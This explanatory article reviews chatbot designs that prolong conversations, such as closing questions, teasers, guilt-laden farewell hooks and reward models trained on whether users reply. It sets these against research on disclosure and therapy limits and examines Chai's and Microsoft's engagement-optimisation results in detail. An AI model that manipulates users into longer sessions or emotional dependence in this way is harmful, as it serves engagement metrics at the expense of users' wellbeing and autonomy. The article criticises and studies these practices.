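# Chatbots Designed to Prolong Conversation and Their Effect on User Dependence

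## What conversation-prolonging designs are and what they are said to affect

A conversation-prolonging design is any instruction, training choice or product feature that makes a chatbot extend a conversation beyond what the user's request needs. The most familiar form is the closing invitation, which is a question, an offer or a request to say more at the end of a reply. Closing invitations appear in general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people use for many tasks and sometimes for support. They also appear in companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai, whose makers sell them as friends, partners or characters.

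Critics suspect a commercial motive. In May 2025, Instagram co-founder Kevin Systrom accused AI companies of pestering users with follow-up questions to "juice engagement", according to Slashdot's *AI Chatbots Are 'Juicing Engagement' Instead of Being Useful, Instagram Co-founder Warns*. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), researchers at the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, warn that such tactics could lead people to over-rely on chatbots as their ability to disengage erodes, though they present this as a possible effect, not a measured one.

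The difference between a reply that lets a conversation end and one that prolongs it can be small. In an invented example, a woman has spent twenty minutes telling a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister. She writes, "Thanks. I feel better now. I'll call her tomorrow." This is a closure point, a moment when the user's purpose has been met and the conversation can end naturally. If the chatbot answers, "I'm glad. I hope the call goes well," she puts the phone down. If it answers, "I'm so glad! What do you think hurt you most about what she said?", it continues the conversation past the closure point. Nothing in that reply is false or unkind, and she can still leave, but she has to ignore a question to do so.

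### The forms it takes

Chen and Hiniker interviewed young adults with AI partners for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) and found that some chatbots ask a question on every turn. An invitation to disclose is narrower than a general question because it asks for feelings or private details. An offer of further work proposes another task, such as drafting interview answers after correcting a cover letter.

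A teaser ends a chatbot's reply by hinting at information the chatbot left out, even though it could have included anything that belonged in the answer. In March 2026 OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that would reduce endings such as "you'll never believe" and "I can tell you three things that…", according to a summary of its release notes on the news site Particle.news.

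Two further forms are the farewell hook and the unprompted message. A farewell hook is a message sent after the user says goodbye that gives them a reason to stay or pressures them to. Designers can also build this pressure into buttons. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* describes a companion app, Cute AI, that gives departing users a choice between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". An unprompted message reopens a chat that had ended or starts one that the user never began. In a passage quoted in NextDraft's *All Talk and No Trousers*, Lila Shroff of The Atlantic describes clicking through the profiles of 20 AI bots on Instagram. Every one of them messaged her first, and one wrote again days later.

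Researchers have no common name for these designs, and their categories don't quite match. Joshi and colleagues list "conversation prolongation" among 37 manipulative patterns. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses "interaction padding" for excessive follow-up questions that prolong a chat. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test of chatbots' social behaviour, checks for "engagement hooks", defined as tactics that prolong a chat, bring the user back or deepen emotional dependency when the request did not call for it. The instructions for the AI model that judges the replies list eight patterns, including cliffhangers, guilt about the user's absence, "I'm always here for you" and more warmth than the request called for. A plain follow-up question is not among the eight, though the general definition could cover one. A chatbot might therefore score well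 on engagement hooks even if it ends every reply with a question.

### Questions that the task needs

Many of the questions chatbots ask have nothing to do with prolonging the conversation. A chatbot asked for a dinner menu needs to know how many guests are coming and whether any of them have allergies to plan it properly. A workable test is whether the user's answer would change the thing the user is waiting for. Asking about the number of guests passes this test, but offering to plan the wine after the menu is finished does not, even if the user welcomes the offer.

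Some designers distinguish suggestions that clarify a request from those that add to it, but use both. *Quality Over Clicks*, a 2026 paper on suggesting follow-up queries to online shoppers, includes a prompt that tells a model to write three follow-up options for the user to click. The type of option depends on how clear the request is. If the intention is unclear, the model should guess at three probable questions. If it is clear but broad, the model should narrow it down. If the request is clear and specific, the model should broaden the scope with "complementary, alternative, or exploratory questions". The prompt has no case in which the model offers nothing. That may be right for a shopper who wants to browse, but in the last case the suggestions add to the request rather than serve it.

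The definition also depends on what the person came for. Huang and colleagues do not count a hook as a violation when the user has explicitly asked for a chatty friend or an always-available companion. This exception seems fair, but it is hard to apply to a lonely person who opens a companion app to pass the evening. That person has requested conversation itself, and it is not obvious how much that request covers.

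### How a chatbot comes by the habit

The most direct way to make a chatbot prolong a conversation is through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model before the user's first message. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026) prints one that tells a customer-service chatbot to answer the customer's questions while also finding out something the company wants to know. On each turn, the model chooses between two strategies. Under "Ask", it must first answer, then write a transitional sentence that refers back to the conversation, gives a reason for the coming question and leads into it. Under "Answer", it must not ask anything. The customer does not see these instructions, so the chatbot seems curious.

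Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, built a companion chatbot called Day, gave it goals for its conversations, and let 22 adults talk to it for a month before revealing those goals in interviews. When Day pressed deeper into a subject, with lines like "I want to know more about how that made you feel", people sometimes felt "pushed". When it changed the subject, they felt it was taking over the conversation.

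Users also write instructions for the model. Many companion apps let them describe a character for it to play, and a clingy or jealous character will react badly to goodbyes. Chen and Hiniker interviewed a woman whose companion begged her not to leave. The companion was based on a mentally ill character from a book she did not know. The character description may explain some of that behavior, which could have occurred even if the company wrote no instructions about goodbyes.

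Chatbots can also pick up the habit of asking questions by imitation, because language models learn by predicting text in which people often ask each other things. Developers can strengthen this habit while trying only to make replies less dull. *Multi-Dimensional Prompt Chaining to Improve Open-Domain Dialogue Generation* (2026) describes a system that has a small model rewrite its own replies to be more "engaging", which the paper ties to novelty and to encouraging the conversation to continue. The model works from examples from a dataset of everyday dialogues. To get unengaging replies for contrast, the researchers told a model to be laconic and passive. A reply that lets the conversation end, such as "I'm glad. I hope the call goes well", can be laconic in the same way.

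The last route is to train on a signal that favours further replies from users, usually through a reward model, which is a second model that scores the chatbot's candidate replies. The developer can have the system generate several replies and send only the highest-scoring one, or adjust the chatbot itself to make high-scoring replies more likely. Either way, the result depends on what the reward model has learned to score. The maker of Chai has trained one on records of whether users wrote back. Because questions tend to get answers, such a model will tend to give high scores to replies that end in questions, and the chatbot will ask more questions without being instructed to.

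A scoring rule meant to capture quality can also favor prolonging conversation. *EthicMind* (2026), a framework for ethical and emotionally sensitive dialogue, uses a model to grade replies from 1 to 10 on "SpecificityAndEngagement". To reach 7, a reply must be tailored to the user and encourage reflection or dialogue. A relevant reply that does little to engage the user gets 5 or 6. The rubric exempts messages that call for no engagement, such as a farewell, but leaves it to the grader whether "I feel better now, I'll call her tomorrow" counts as one. If the message is not classed as a farewell, a reply that lets the conversation end loses marks. *EthicMind* uses these scores for evaluation, but a developer who trained a chatbot on them would be teaching it to prolong conversations.

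A chatbot can prolong conversations without anyone intending it to. Shi and colleagues define manipulative patterns in language models as strategies that may be "intentional or emergent", and judge them by their observable effect on users. Joshi and colleagues agree that a pattern can emerge without any intent to deceive, and add that it may persist despite a company's attempts to remove it. They still hold companies responsible, because some products show these patterns and others don't, which indicates that design choices often lay the foundation for them even when nobody chose the chatbot's exact words.

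### ELIZA, 1966

Conversation-prolonging designs are about as old as the chatbot. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the early 1960s, and its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who reflected clients' statements back to them. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains that the program scans the user's sentence for a keyword, splits the sentence around it according to a template, and fits the pieces into a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", the program finds "you" and "me", keeps the word between them, discards what came before, and produces "What makes you think I hate you". In the sample conversation, the user types "Men are all alike" and ELIZA replies "IN WHAT WAY?"

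Nearly everything in the script prompts the user to reply. When the program finds no keyword, it can fall back on "PLEASE GO ON", or return to something the user said earlier. It has rules for prompting the user even after good news. If the woman with the quarrelsome sister had typed "I feel better now", the matching rule would have begun with "TELL ME MORE ABOUT SUCH FEELINGS". If she had typed "I am better", the program would have replied "HOW HAVE I HELPED YOU TO BE BETTER".

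ELIZA's questions had no commercial purpose. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum set out to build a platform for research on how people interpret, and misinterpret, a conversation with a machine, not to invent a chatbot. The questions solved a technical problem, because a program that only asks needs to know almost nothing about the world. Weizenbaum observed that a psychiatrist can hear about a long boat ride and say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant, because the patient assumes the request has a purpose. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) confirms that the technique was this simple. The original code, restored to working order and running the 1966 script with some typing errors corrected, reproduced the published conversation almost exactly.

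### Three outcomes, and how researchers measure them

Arguments about prolonging usually run three things together: how long people talk, how dependent they become, and how well they disclose.

Session length, the number of minutes or messages in one sitting, is easy to count but also easy to misread. Answering even one invitation at the end of a chatbot's reply raises the message count, so a rise in messages may show only that people answer questions. Length is also weak evidence of whether the chatbot or the user is prolonging the conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) measured how many messages were still to come after a given message, and found that conversations ran more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. A correlation in chat logs can't show whether the romance kept people there or whether people who were already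 absorbed both flirted more and stayed longer.

A longer session also does not mean that the person will come back. Retention, the share of users still using a product some days after they started, and return visits are measured separately from session length. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) examined 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a site where visitors compare AI models. It studied slow answers, not closing invitations, but it measured both whether visitors continued a conversation and whether they returned. For each step of slowness on a logarithmic scale, the share of visitors who asked a second question fell by about 2 percentage points. The share who returned on another day within a week barely changed, and that change was not clearly distinguishable from zero.

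Emotional dependence means relying on the chatbot to manage feelings, and becoming distressed when it is unavailable or neglecting other support. Researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires, but these cover different things, so a person could score high on one and unremarkably on another. The Affective Dependence Scale comes from research on dependence between people and covers needing the other party and struggling without them. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale draws on addiction research and covers preoccupation and loss of control. The Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale draws on attachment theory and measures whether people seek reassurance from an AI or keep it at a distance.

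Continued use is a poor measure of dependence or enjoyment. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to either a companion chatbot or word games for 21 days, and asked four weeks later who had continued. Fourteen people had continued using the chatbot, while 40 had continued with the word games, including 26 who were still playing. By that measure the word games were more habit-forming, but this does not show that the players had come to depend on them for comfort. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), an experimental study, started from the hypothesis that farewell hooks might increase engagement without making the conversation more enjoyable.

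Disclosure quality is how informative, specific, deep and useful to the user a disclosure is, regardless of its length. It is the hardest of the three to measure because someone has to read and judge what people wrote. It is also where chatbots differ most from social media. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told 404 Media that in place of infinite scroll "we get a follow-up action after each prompt". Users can scroll a feed without writing anything, but they have to write to answer a chatbot's closing invitation. If the woman in the example answers the question about what hurt her most, she may name something she had not seen before and can use when she calls her sister. Or she may tell the story of the quarrel a third time, which could add just as many messages to the log.

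## What psychology and therapy practice say about asking for more and about stopping

A friend or a therapist might well ask the woman who quarrelled with her sister what hurt her most. Psychologists have studied such questions between people for decades, and have found that people like those who ask about them and that putting a painful experience into words can help a little. They have also found cases where more talk was associated with worse symptoms, which is partly why therapists keep rules about time, questions and endings. Almost none of this research involved a chatbot, so it can only suggest how a chatbot's closing invitations might affect users.

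### Questions and liking

Huang, Yeomans and colleagues (2017), in *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask*, put 398 people in separate cubicles and had them get acquainted in pairs by instant message. They secretly told one person in each pair to ask either at least nine questions or at most four. After 15 minutes the chat closed and everyone rated their partner. People liked the frequent askers more, with an average rating of 5.79 compared with 5.31 for the others. The gap was 0.35 standard deviations (d = 0.35). If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who was asked more questions would like their partner more about 60 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. A second experiment, with 338 people online, found a d of 0.27. The askers did not expect their questions to make a difference.

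Follow-up questions, which invite the partner to elaborate on what they have just said, were the only kind of question that predicted liking. People who often jumped to a new topic came across as less responsive, meaning less understanding, validating and caring. When 612 outsiders read the transcripts of the second experiment, they liked the frequent askers no more than the others. People seem to like those who show interest in them much more than they like inquisitive people in general. A chatbot's closing invitation is often a follow-up question of this kind. Huang and colleagues recommend follow-ups as "an easy and effective way to keep the conversation going".

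The experiments did not measure whether the questions benefited the people answering them. They also could not measure session length, because every chat window closed at 15 minutes. They did test how much the askers learned, by having them guess their partner's tastes in areas such as cooking and sports. People told to ask many questions guessed slightly better than those told to ask few, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Among people given no instructions, those who asked more questions also learned more.

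In the first experiment, people with no instructions asked a question in about 28% of their messages, and those told to ask a lot did so in 39%. A chatbot that ends every reply with a question far exceeds any rate the experiment tested. Huang and colleagues suspect that liking falls again when someone asks too much and reveals too little, and they propose testing what happens when a person asks fifty questions.

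Their third study is weaker. In recordings of 110 speed daters, those who asked more follow-up questions got more offers of a second date, but the link faded once the analysis allowed for how desirable each dater was in general. Kluger and Malloy (2019), in *Question Asking as a Dyadic Behavior*, reanalysed the same dates and found that asking more questions tended to go with fewer second dates, at least for men. They also argue that asking questions differs from listening. The original team rejected the reanalysis. An independent audit later led to *Correction to "It doesn't hurt to ask"*, which reports minor errors and leaves every conclusion unchanged. The evidence for asking questions therefore comes from the two experiments, which support the modest claim that a moderate number of follow-up questions over a quarter of an hour makes a stranger somewhat more likeable.

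### Taking turns

Psychologists have a theory of how questions and answers gradually lead to friendship. Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor, in their 1973 book *Social Penetration*, proposed that people become close by revealing gradually more private things, each roughly matching what the other reveals. Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver added in 1988 that disclosure brings people closer when the listener's response makes the speaker feel understood, valued and cared for. In a well-known procedure that Arthur Aron and colleagues published in 1997, experimenters give two strangers a list of increasingly intimate questions, such as "What is your most treasured memory?", and both answer every one.

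Taking turns seems to matter in itself. Sprecher, Treger and colleagues (2013), in *Taking turns*, had some pairs of strangers alternate between asking and answering across two conversations. In other pairs, one person did all the disclosing in the first conversation and all the listening in the second. After the first conversation, the pairs who alternated liked each other more, felt closer and had enjoyed it more. These differences remained after the second, even though by then everyone had both talked and listened.

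This theory is hard to apply to a chatbot, which has no private life to reveal. If the chatbot only asks questions, only the user discloses anything. If it invents a past and feelings to make the exchange seem mutual, it may well produce more closeness, but that closeness would be based on a fiction. Pace is also a problem, because people usually wait for some sign of trust before asking a stranger about something painful, while a chatbot can ask in its first reply.

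### Fifteen minutes with a notepad

A stronger defence of asking for painful material is that disclosure helps the person who discloses, whoever is listening. The classic experiment had no listener. Pennebaker and Beall (1986), in *Confronting a Traumatic Event*, had 46 students write for 15 minutes on four consecutive evenings. Some described trivial things, such as their shoes. The others had to write about the facts of a trauma, their feelings about it, or both. One woman wrote about teaching her brother to sail and how he drowned on his first solo outing. An experimenter came back to end each session, and the students dropped their essays in a box without anyone commenting on them.

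In Pennebaker and Beall's experiment, students who wrote about both facts and feelings were in a worse mood straight afterwards. But over the next six months they visited the student health centre for illness an average of 0.54 times, the same as in the eleven weeks before the experiment. In the other three groups, the average rose from about 0.3 visits to between 1.3 and 1.6. Some rise was to be expected, because the later period was longer and included the winter. The difference between the groups just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .055), and each group had only 11 or 12 people. Pennebaker and Beall called the results "promising rather than definitive".

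Hundreds of studies followed. In the standard procedure, as Pennebaker (1997) describes it, people write for 15 to 30 minutes a day on three to five consecutive days, usually in a laboratory and with no feedback. Reinhold, Bürkner and Holling (2018), in *Effects of expressive writing on depressive symptoms*, recount how the estimated benefit shrank as studies accumulated. A 1998 meta-analysis of 13 studies found an average effect of d = 0.49, which its author thought comparable to other psychological treatments. Frattaroli (2006), in *Experimental disclosure and its moderators*, pooled 146 randomised studies and found an average correlation of .075, or a d of about 0.15. With an effect of that size, a person who wrote about something painful would do better than one who didn't in about 54 of 100 random comparisons.

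Reinhold and colleagues then pooled 39 trials in physically healthy adults without post-traumatic stress disorder and found no significant lasting effect on depressive symptoms. A 2023 meta-analysis by Guo, summarised in Simply Psychology's *Expressive Writing for Anxiety, Depression, & Stress*, looked at studies with long follow-ups. It found a small reduction in depression, anxiety and stress of 0.12 standard deviations, which appeared only after a delay. Some groups may gain more. *The Use of Expressive Writing in Healthcare Professionals*, a systematic review, reports fairly consistent improvements in depressive and trauma symptoms among health workers, but little change in anxiety. Writing about painful things probably helps a little on average, and it costs almost nothing.

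Some of this research is evidence for writing more. Frattaroli and Reinhold and colleagues both found larger effects with more sessions. Frattaroli also found larger effects with longer sessions and instructions that gave more direction, and Reinhold and colleagues found them with more specific topics. A chatbot that asks a precise question might therefore do more good than one that lets the user ramble. But in the standard procedure, sessions last up to half an hour and are a day apart, so these findings are very limited evidence about the effects of a third hour with a chatbot at night.

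What people write also seems to affect how much they benefit. In earlier work that Reinhold and colleagues describe, those who benefited most used more words about cause and insight, such as "because" and "realize". Pennebaker concluded that they were forming a coherent story of what had happened. The writing studies can't show whether a chatbot's questions help people form such a story or only lead them to repeat themselves. Participants in those studies decided for themselves what to write next, without a chatbot's closing invitation to set the subject.

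How people feel during or just after an exercise can be a misleading measure of its effect. Anyone who had judged Pennebaker and Beall's experiment by how the students felt at the end of each evening would have concluded that it harmed them. Conversely, a conversation that feels good while it lasts may leave someone worse off.

### Co-rumination

Amanda Rose, a developmental psychologist, found a pattern of this second kind among schoolchildren. In *Co-Rumination in the Friendships of Girls and Boys* (2002), she introduced the term co-rumination for repeatedly going over problems and bad feelings with another person without moving towards resolution. Her questionnaire asked 608 pupils in the third to ninth grades (roughly ages 8 to 15), among other things, whether they and their friends keep talking about a problem after both know all the details, and whether they encourage each other to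 go on. Pupils who co-ruminated more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Girls co-ruminated more than boys.

A single survey cannot show what came first, so Rose, Carlson and Waller (2007) followed 813 pupils for six months in *Prospective Associations of Co-Rumination With Friendship and Emotional Adjustment*. Co-rumination predicted better friendships among both girls and boys, but it predicted rising symptoms of depression and anxiety only among girls. The researchers did not assign children to co-ruminate, so something else, such as a bad year at home, could explain part of the rise in symptoms.

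The finding matters for chatbots because the benefit and the harm occurred together. A company that asked its users only whether they felt close to the chatbot or enjoyed talking to it would measure the friendship benefit Rose found but miss the harm.

Adults who use chatbots describe something similar. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 people in the United States who used general assistants for emotional support. One recalled that the continued questions "really made me spiral worse", and that a later conversation with a human therapist resolved what the chatbot had amplified. Another took her troubles to a chatbot because friends get "fatigued" if you are always complaining. A friend's fatigue is unpleasant to run into, but it ends conversations that a chatbot, which doesn't tire, can continue.

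People still have reason to confide their troubles. Pennebaker and Beall cite a survey of people whose spouses had died by suicide or in accidents, in which those who confided less ruminated more. Co-rumination, as Rose measured it, happens between two children who both have problems, whereas a chatbot has none. A chatbot could in principle steer a user towards a decision instead of discussing the problem again, if its makers trained it to do so.

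### When prompting people to talk did not help

Trials of psychological debriefing come closer to testing what happens when someone prompts a distressed person to say more. In a debriefing, a trained worker sees a survivor once, soon after a traumatic event, and asks them to describe what happened, what they thought and what they felt. Hospitals and emergency services widely adopted it, hoping to prevent PTSD.

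The results were disappointing, and some were alarming. In *Randomised Controlled Trial of Psychological Debriefing for Victims of Acute Burn Trauma*, Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 133 people with burns to a debriefing or no intervention. Thirteen months later, 26% of the debriefed group had PTSD, compared with 9% of the others. The debriefed patients happened to have more severe burns and more distress at the start, which may explain some of the difference.

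Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs (2000), in *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims*, followed up patients three years after their accidents. The patients who might have seemed most in need of a chance to talk were those who initially had many intrusive memories and tried hard to avoid reminders of the accident. They had generally recovered if they had not been debriefed, but still had symptoms if they had. Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002) pooled the trials for the Cochrane review *Psychological Debriefing for Preventing Post Traumatic Stress Disorder*. They found no evidence that a single session prevented the disorder and recommended an end to compulsory debriefing.

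These trials compared one session with none. They didn't vary how many questions the worker asked or whether the worker ended with a question. They also don't show that talking about trauma is harmful, since several effective treatments for PTSD require patients to go over the event in detail. Reinhold and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nine studies in which trained therapists conducted writing exercises with PTSD patients, and the average effect was large, at 0.81 standard deviations.

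It is not settled why the same activity helps in one setting and fails in the other. One plausible reason is that everyone received debriefing, including people who would have recovered without it and people who weren't ready, and that nobody stayed to help with whatever feelings it brought up. An automatic closing invitation also goes to every user, and the chatbot has no way to check on them the next morning.

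### How therapists limit a conversation

Therapists often ask people for painful disclosures, but within limits, and the most visible limit is time. A session commonly lasts about fifty minutes, and both people know in advance when it will end. The psychiatrists Gutheil and Gabbard (1993), in *The Concept of Boundaries in Clinical Practice*, point out that this can reassure patients, who know that the stress of reliving something will last only for a set time. After the session, the client also returns to ordinary life and can try things out there. Vecchione and colleagues make the same point against chatbots, noting that the intervals in clinical care give patients time to process what they have heard and to develop coping skills outside the room.

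Many therapists limit how many questions they ask in a session. Motivational interviewing, which William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed to help people change habits such as heavy drinking, relies more on reflections, or statements of what the client seems to mean. Miller and Rollnick warn of a "question-answer trap", in which the client becomes passive, giving short answers and waiting for the next question. A manual for scoring these sessions rates one reflection per question as fair and two as good, though these thresholds are based on expert opinion.

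In the case of the quarrel, when the woman says, "I feel better now. I'll call her tomorrow", a therapist using this method might reply, "You know what you want to say to her." She can then say more or just agree and leave. A reflection shows as much attention as a question, perhaps more, without requiring an answer. Developers who want a chatbot to seem attentive without prolonging the conversation could have it use reflections in the same way.

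Gutheil and Gabbard are also the usual source for the distinction between a boundary crossing and a boundary violation. A crossing is any departure from the usual limits of therapy, and it may be harmless or even kind. A violation is a crossing that harms the patient. If a therapist lets a session run twenty minutes over because a client has just learned of a death, that is a crossing, and most colleagues would approve. If the same therapist runs over every week with a client whose company she enjoys, and the client starts arranging his life around those extra minutes, it has probably become a violation. An observer can learn little from one overlong session, because the judgment depends on the context, the pattern and whose needs the extra time serves. Likewise, nobody can tell from a chatbot's closing invitation in one conversation whether it served the user.

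Therapy as a whole also ends, and therapist and client usually plan for this in advance. They review what has changed and discuss what the client will do if the trouble returns. Standard 10.10 of the American Psychological Association (APA) ethics code, adopted in 2002, requires psychologists to end therapy when it becomes reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, is not likely to benefit from it, or is being harmed by continuing. In most cases they must first offer counselling about the ending and, where appropriate, suggest other providers.

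The standard guards against a financial temptation similar to one chatbot makers face. Therapists in private practice earn money for every session, and a contented client who no longer needs help is easy income. The standard is a written rule, and clients can complain to a licensing board, so the profession doesn't rely on therapists' good character alone.

### Where the comparison with therapy breaks down

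A chatbot does not have a therapist's duty of care or a licence to lose, and it has no treatment plan by which to judge when the work is done. It is also available at any hour. In Vecchione and colleagues' diary study, sessions lasted from fifteen minutes to four hours, and people sometimes kept the chatbot open in the background while they cooked or worked. Therapy clients are meant to practise coping on their own between sessions, but when a chatbot is used this way, that interval can disappear.

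Chatbots need not copy every limit that therapists keep. Some reasons for the fifty-minute session, such as the next client in the waiting room, don't apply to software. Most people who ask a general assistant for help aren't in therapy and haven't asked for it. Many of Vecchione and colleagues' participants used the chatbot when a therapist wasn't available, or for worries that seemed too small to bring to a friend. Some had given up therapy because they couldn't afford it. If a chatbot shut them out after fifty minutes, they would have nobody to talk to. The most transferable part of a therapist's practice is noticing when a person has got what they came for and then letting them go.

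Professional bodies have mostly addressed the broader question of whether people should use chatbots for emotional support at all. In June 2025 the APA issued a health advisory on artificial intelligence and adolescent well-being, in which it called for healthy boundaries in young people's relationships with simulated companions. In November 2025 it issued another, on generative AI chatbots and wellness apps, in which it told the public not to rely on them as a substitute for care from a qualified professional and urged developers and others to prevent unhealthy dependence on them. The advisories are expert judgements, not experiments, and they don't establish how much of any dependence comes from the way a chatbot ends its replies.

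Crisis lines are the clearest exception to any rule in favour of ending a conversation. When a caller is thinking of suicide, a counsellor asks about it directly, keeps the person talking until the immediate danger has passed, and tries to agree on a plan for the next few hours. *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (Gould, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) studied 1,085 suicidal callers to US crisis lines and found that their suicidal feelings eased during the call. The study had no comparison group, so some might have felt better anyway. Still, few people would want a counsellor to accept "I'm fine now, bye" from someone who had just mentioned a stockpile of pills, and a chatbot that accepted it to avoid prolonging the conversation would be dangerous.

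The counsellor is nonetheless working towards ending the call. Each question helps establish whether the caller is safe, and the answer changes what the counsellor does next. Once the caller is safe and has a plan, the counsellor can say goodbye. A chatbot that adds an invitation such as "Want to tell me more?" to every reply, whatever the user has said, has no similar point at which to stop.

Abrupt endings can also do harm, particularly after a long attachment. One of Vecchione and colleagues' participants had spent months building a romantic companion on ChatGPT. When OpenAI withdrew the model behind it, he felt that the company had "lobotomized" her. He rebuilt what he could on another platform, but considered the result a copy of a copy. A therapist who ended treatment without notice would probably breach the APA's standard, which expects some preparation for the end and a suggestion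 of where to go next. A model update normally comes with neither, and the break reminders that some laws now require appear at fixed intervals, regardless of what the user is saying at the time.

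## Live tests by companies that train chatbots to get another reply

Companies with millions of users usually judge a chatbot by how many messages people send or whether they come back the next day, rather than by asking them whether they got what they came for. A company can compare versions of a chatbot with an A/B test, which gives each version to a randomly chosen group of users. Because the groups are random, these tests are good evidence about session length and retention, but they seldom measure anything else about the users.

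### How Chai trained on whether users kept writing

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research, the company behind the companion app Chai, got people to talk to its chatbots for longer. The researchers used GPT-J, a language model far weaker than today's, and trained it further on novels because ordinary conversational data made it bland.

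Their main measure was mean conversation length (MCL), the average number of messages a user sends in one session. If D is a collection of sessions and |C| is the number of user messages in session C, then

MCL(D) = (1 / |D|) × Σ |C|

The mean session length is the total number of user messages divided by the number of sessions. For example, three sessions of 4, 10 and 16 messages have a mean length of 10. Irvine and colleagues chose this measure because they assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it longer and be more likely to return.

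The researchers next labelled past replies as engaging or not. Paying people to label them would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers used users' behaviour instead. A reply got a 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after it, and a 0 if not. With K = 1, any reply that the user answered counts as engaging. The researchers got longer chats with K = 2, which also gives the second-to-last reply a 0, on the theory that users may lose interest slightly before they leave.

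Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister has a six-turn chat, where each turn is one message from her and one reply. With K = 2, the first four replies get a 1 because at least two more messages from her follow each of them. Only one message follows the fifth reply and none follows the sixth, so both get a 0. Now suppose the fifth reply was the one that helped her decide what to do. She wrote, "Thanks. I feel better now. I'll call her tomorrow," the chatbot wished her luck, and she left. The fifth reply was the most useful in the conversation, but it gets the same label as a reply that bored her into leaving.

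The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, which estimates how likely a new reply is to count as engaging:

R(rᵢ) = P(yᵢ = 1 | rᵢ, u₁…uᵢ, r₁…rᵢ₋₁)

rᵢ is the chatbot's reply on turn i and yᵢ is its label. The other terms are the user's messages so far (u₁ to uᵢ) and the chatbot's earlier replies (r₁ to rᵢ₋₁). The score R is the probability that the label is 1, given the reply and the conversation before it.

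The chatbot itself stayed the same. On each turn it generated N different replies, usually four, and the system sent the one with the highest score:

chosen reply = the r, among the N candidates, for which R(r) is largest

The effect is easy to see with invented scores for four possible answers to "I feel better now. I'll call her tomorrow."

| Candidate reply | Invented score |
|---|---|
| That sounds like a good plan. | 0.31 |
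| I'm glad. I hope the call goes well. | 0.35 |
| You know what you want to say to her. | 0.44 |
| I'm so glad! What do you think hurt you most about what she said? | 0.68 |

The system would send the question.

Irvine and colleagues did not report how many of the chosen replies ended in a question, so it is unknown whether Chai's reward model favoured questions. The model may instead have favoured flirting, cliffhangers or better writing.

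### What Chai's tests found

Each live test compared the chatbot with and without a reward model. The shorter tests followed users for twelve hours, or longer if a group had produced fewer than 20,000 sessions. Irvine and colleagues trained reward models on between 62,000 and 24 million examples, and each tenfold increase raised the gain in conversation length by about 11 percentage points. With all 24 million, conversations were about 50% longer than without a reward model, though part of that gain came from giving the model more of each conversation as input. Choosing among 16 candidate replies instead of 4 added about 14% to conversation length, but generating them took four times as much computation.

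The paper's summary reports that conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. The 70% figure appears only in the summary. The largest increase among the individual results is 54%, and part of it came from switching to a different version of GPT-J. The paper also reads like a draft, with "X%" in places where a number belongs, so 50% is a safer figure for the increase in conversation length.

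The retention result comes from a separate thirty-day test of new users, in groups of at least 10,000. It compared three reward models. One predicted whether the user would keep writing, another whether the user would accept the reply rather than press a button for a different one, and the third whether both would happen. All the changes are relative to using no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
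|---|---|---|
| User keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

A relative rise of 30% would mean, for example, that 13 users in 100 were still using the chatbot after a month instead of 10. Training only on whether people kept writing produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Training on whether people accepted the reply barely lengthened conversations, yet it raised retention twice as much. People may answer a message without wanting to come back for more.

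None of these labels measures wellbeing. The label is 1 whether a user writes again because he is laughing or because he is upset and can't sleep. Chai asked users to rate some replies, but 84% of the ratings were the maximum four stars, and reward models trained on these ratings lengthened conversations by less than 10%.

The main measure of conversation length also left out the heaviest users, whose dependence would be most worrying. On one day in October 2022, Chai recorded 531,044 conversations. Half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500, and 0.1%, or roughly 500 conversations, had more than 5,000. Because a few enormous conversations can distort an average, Irvine and colleagues made the sensible statistical choice to calculate the mean only from conversations with at most 100 messages.

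### Turns per session at Microsoft

Microsoft had set a similar target years before. It launched XiaoIce in China in 2014 as a companion with the persona of an 18-year-old girl, and by 2018 it had 660 million users. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, explain that they optimized it for "conversation-turns per session", the average number of turns in a sitting. The average rose from 5 in the first version to 23. In Microsoft's own user study, conversations between people averaged 9.

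Zhou and colleagues knew that a chatbot could inflate this number. They warn that a bland question such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can lengthen the current conversation, but few people will want to talk again to a chatbot that keeps asking it. They therefore averaged the number over one to six months. They also added tools for things like weather and music, even though these shorten sessions by giving people what they want sooner. Averaging over months is a reasonable safeguard against the crudest closing invitations, because users who get tired of them will leave.

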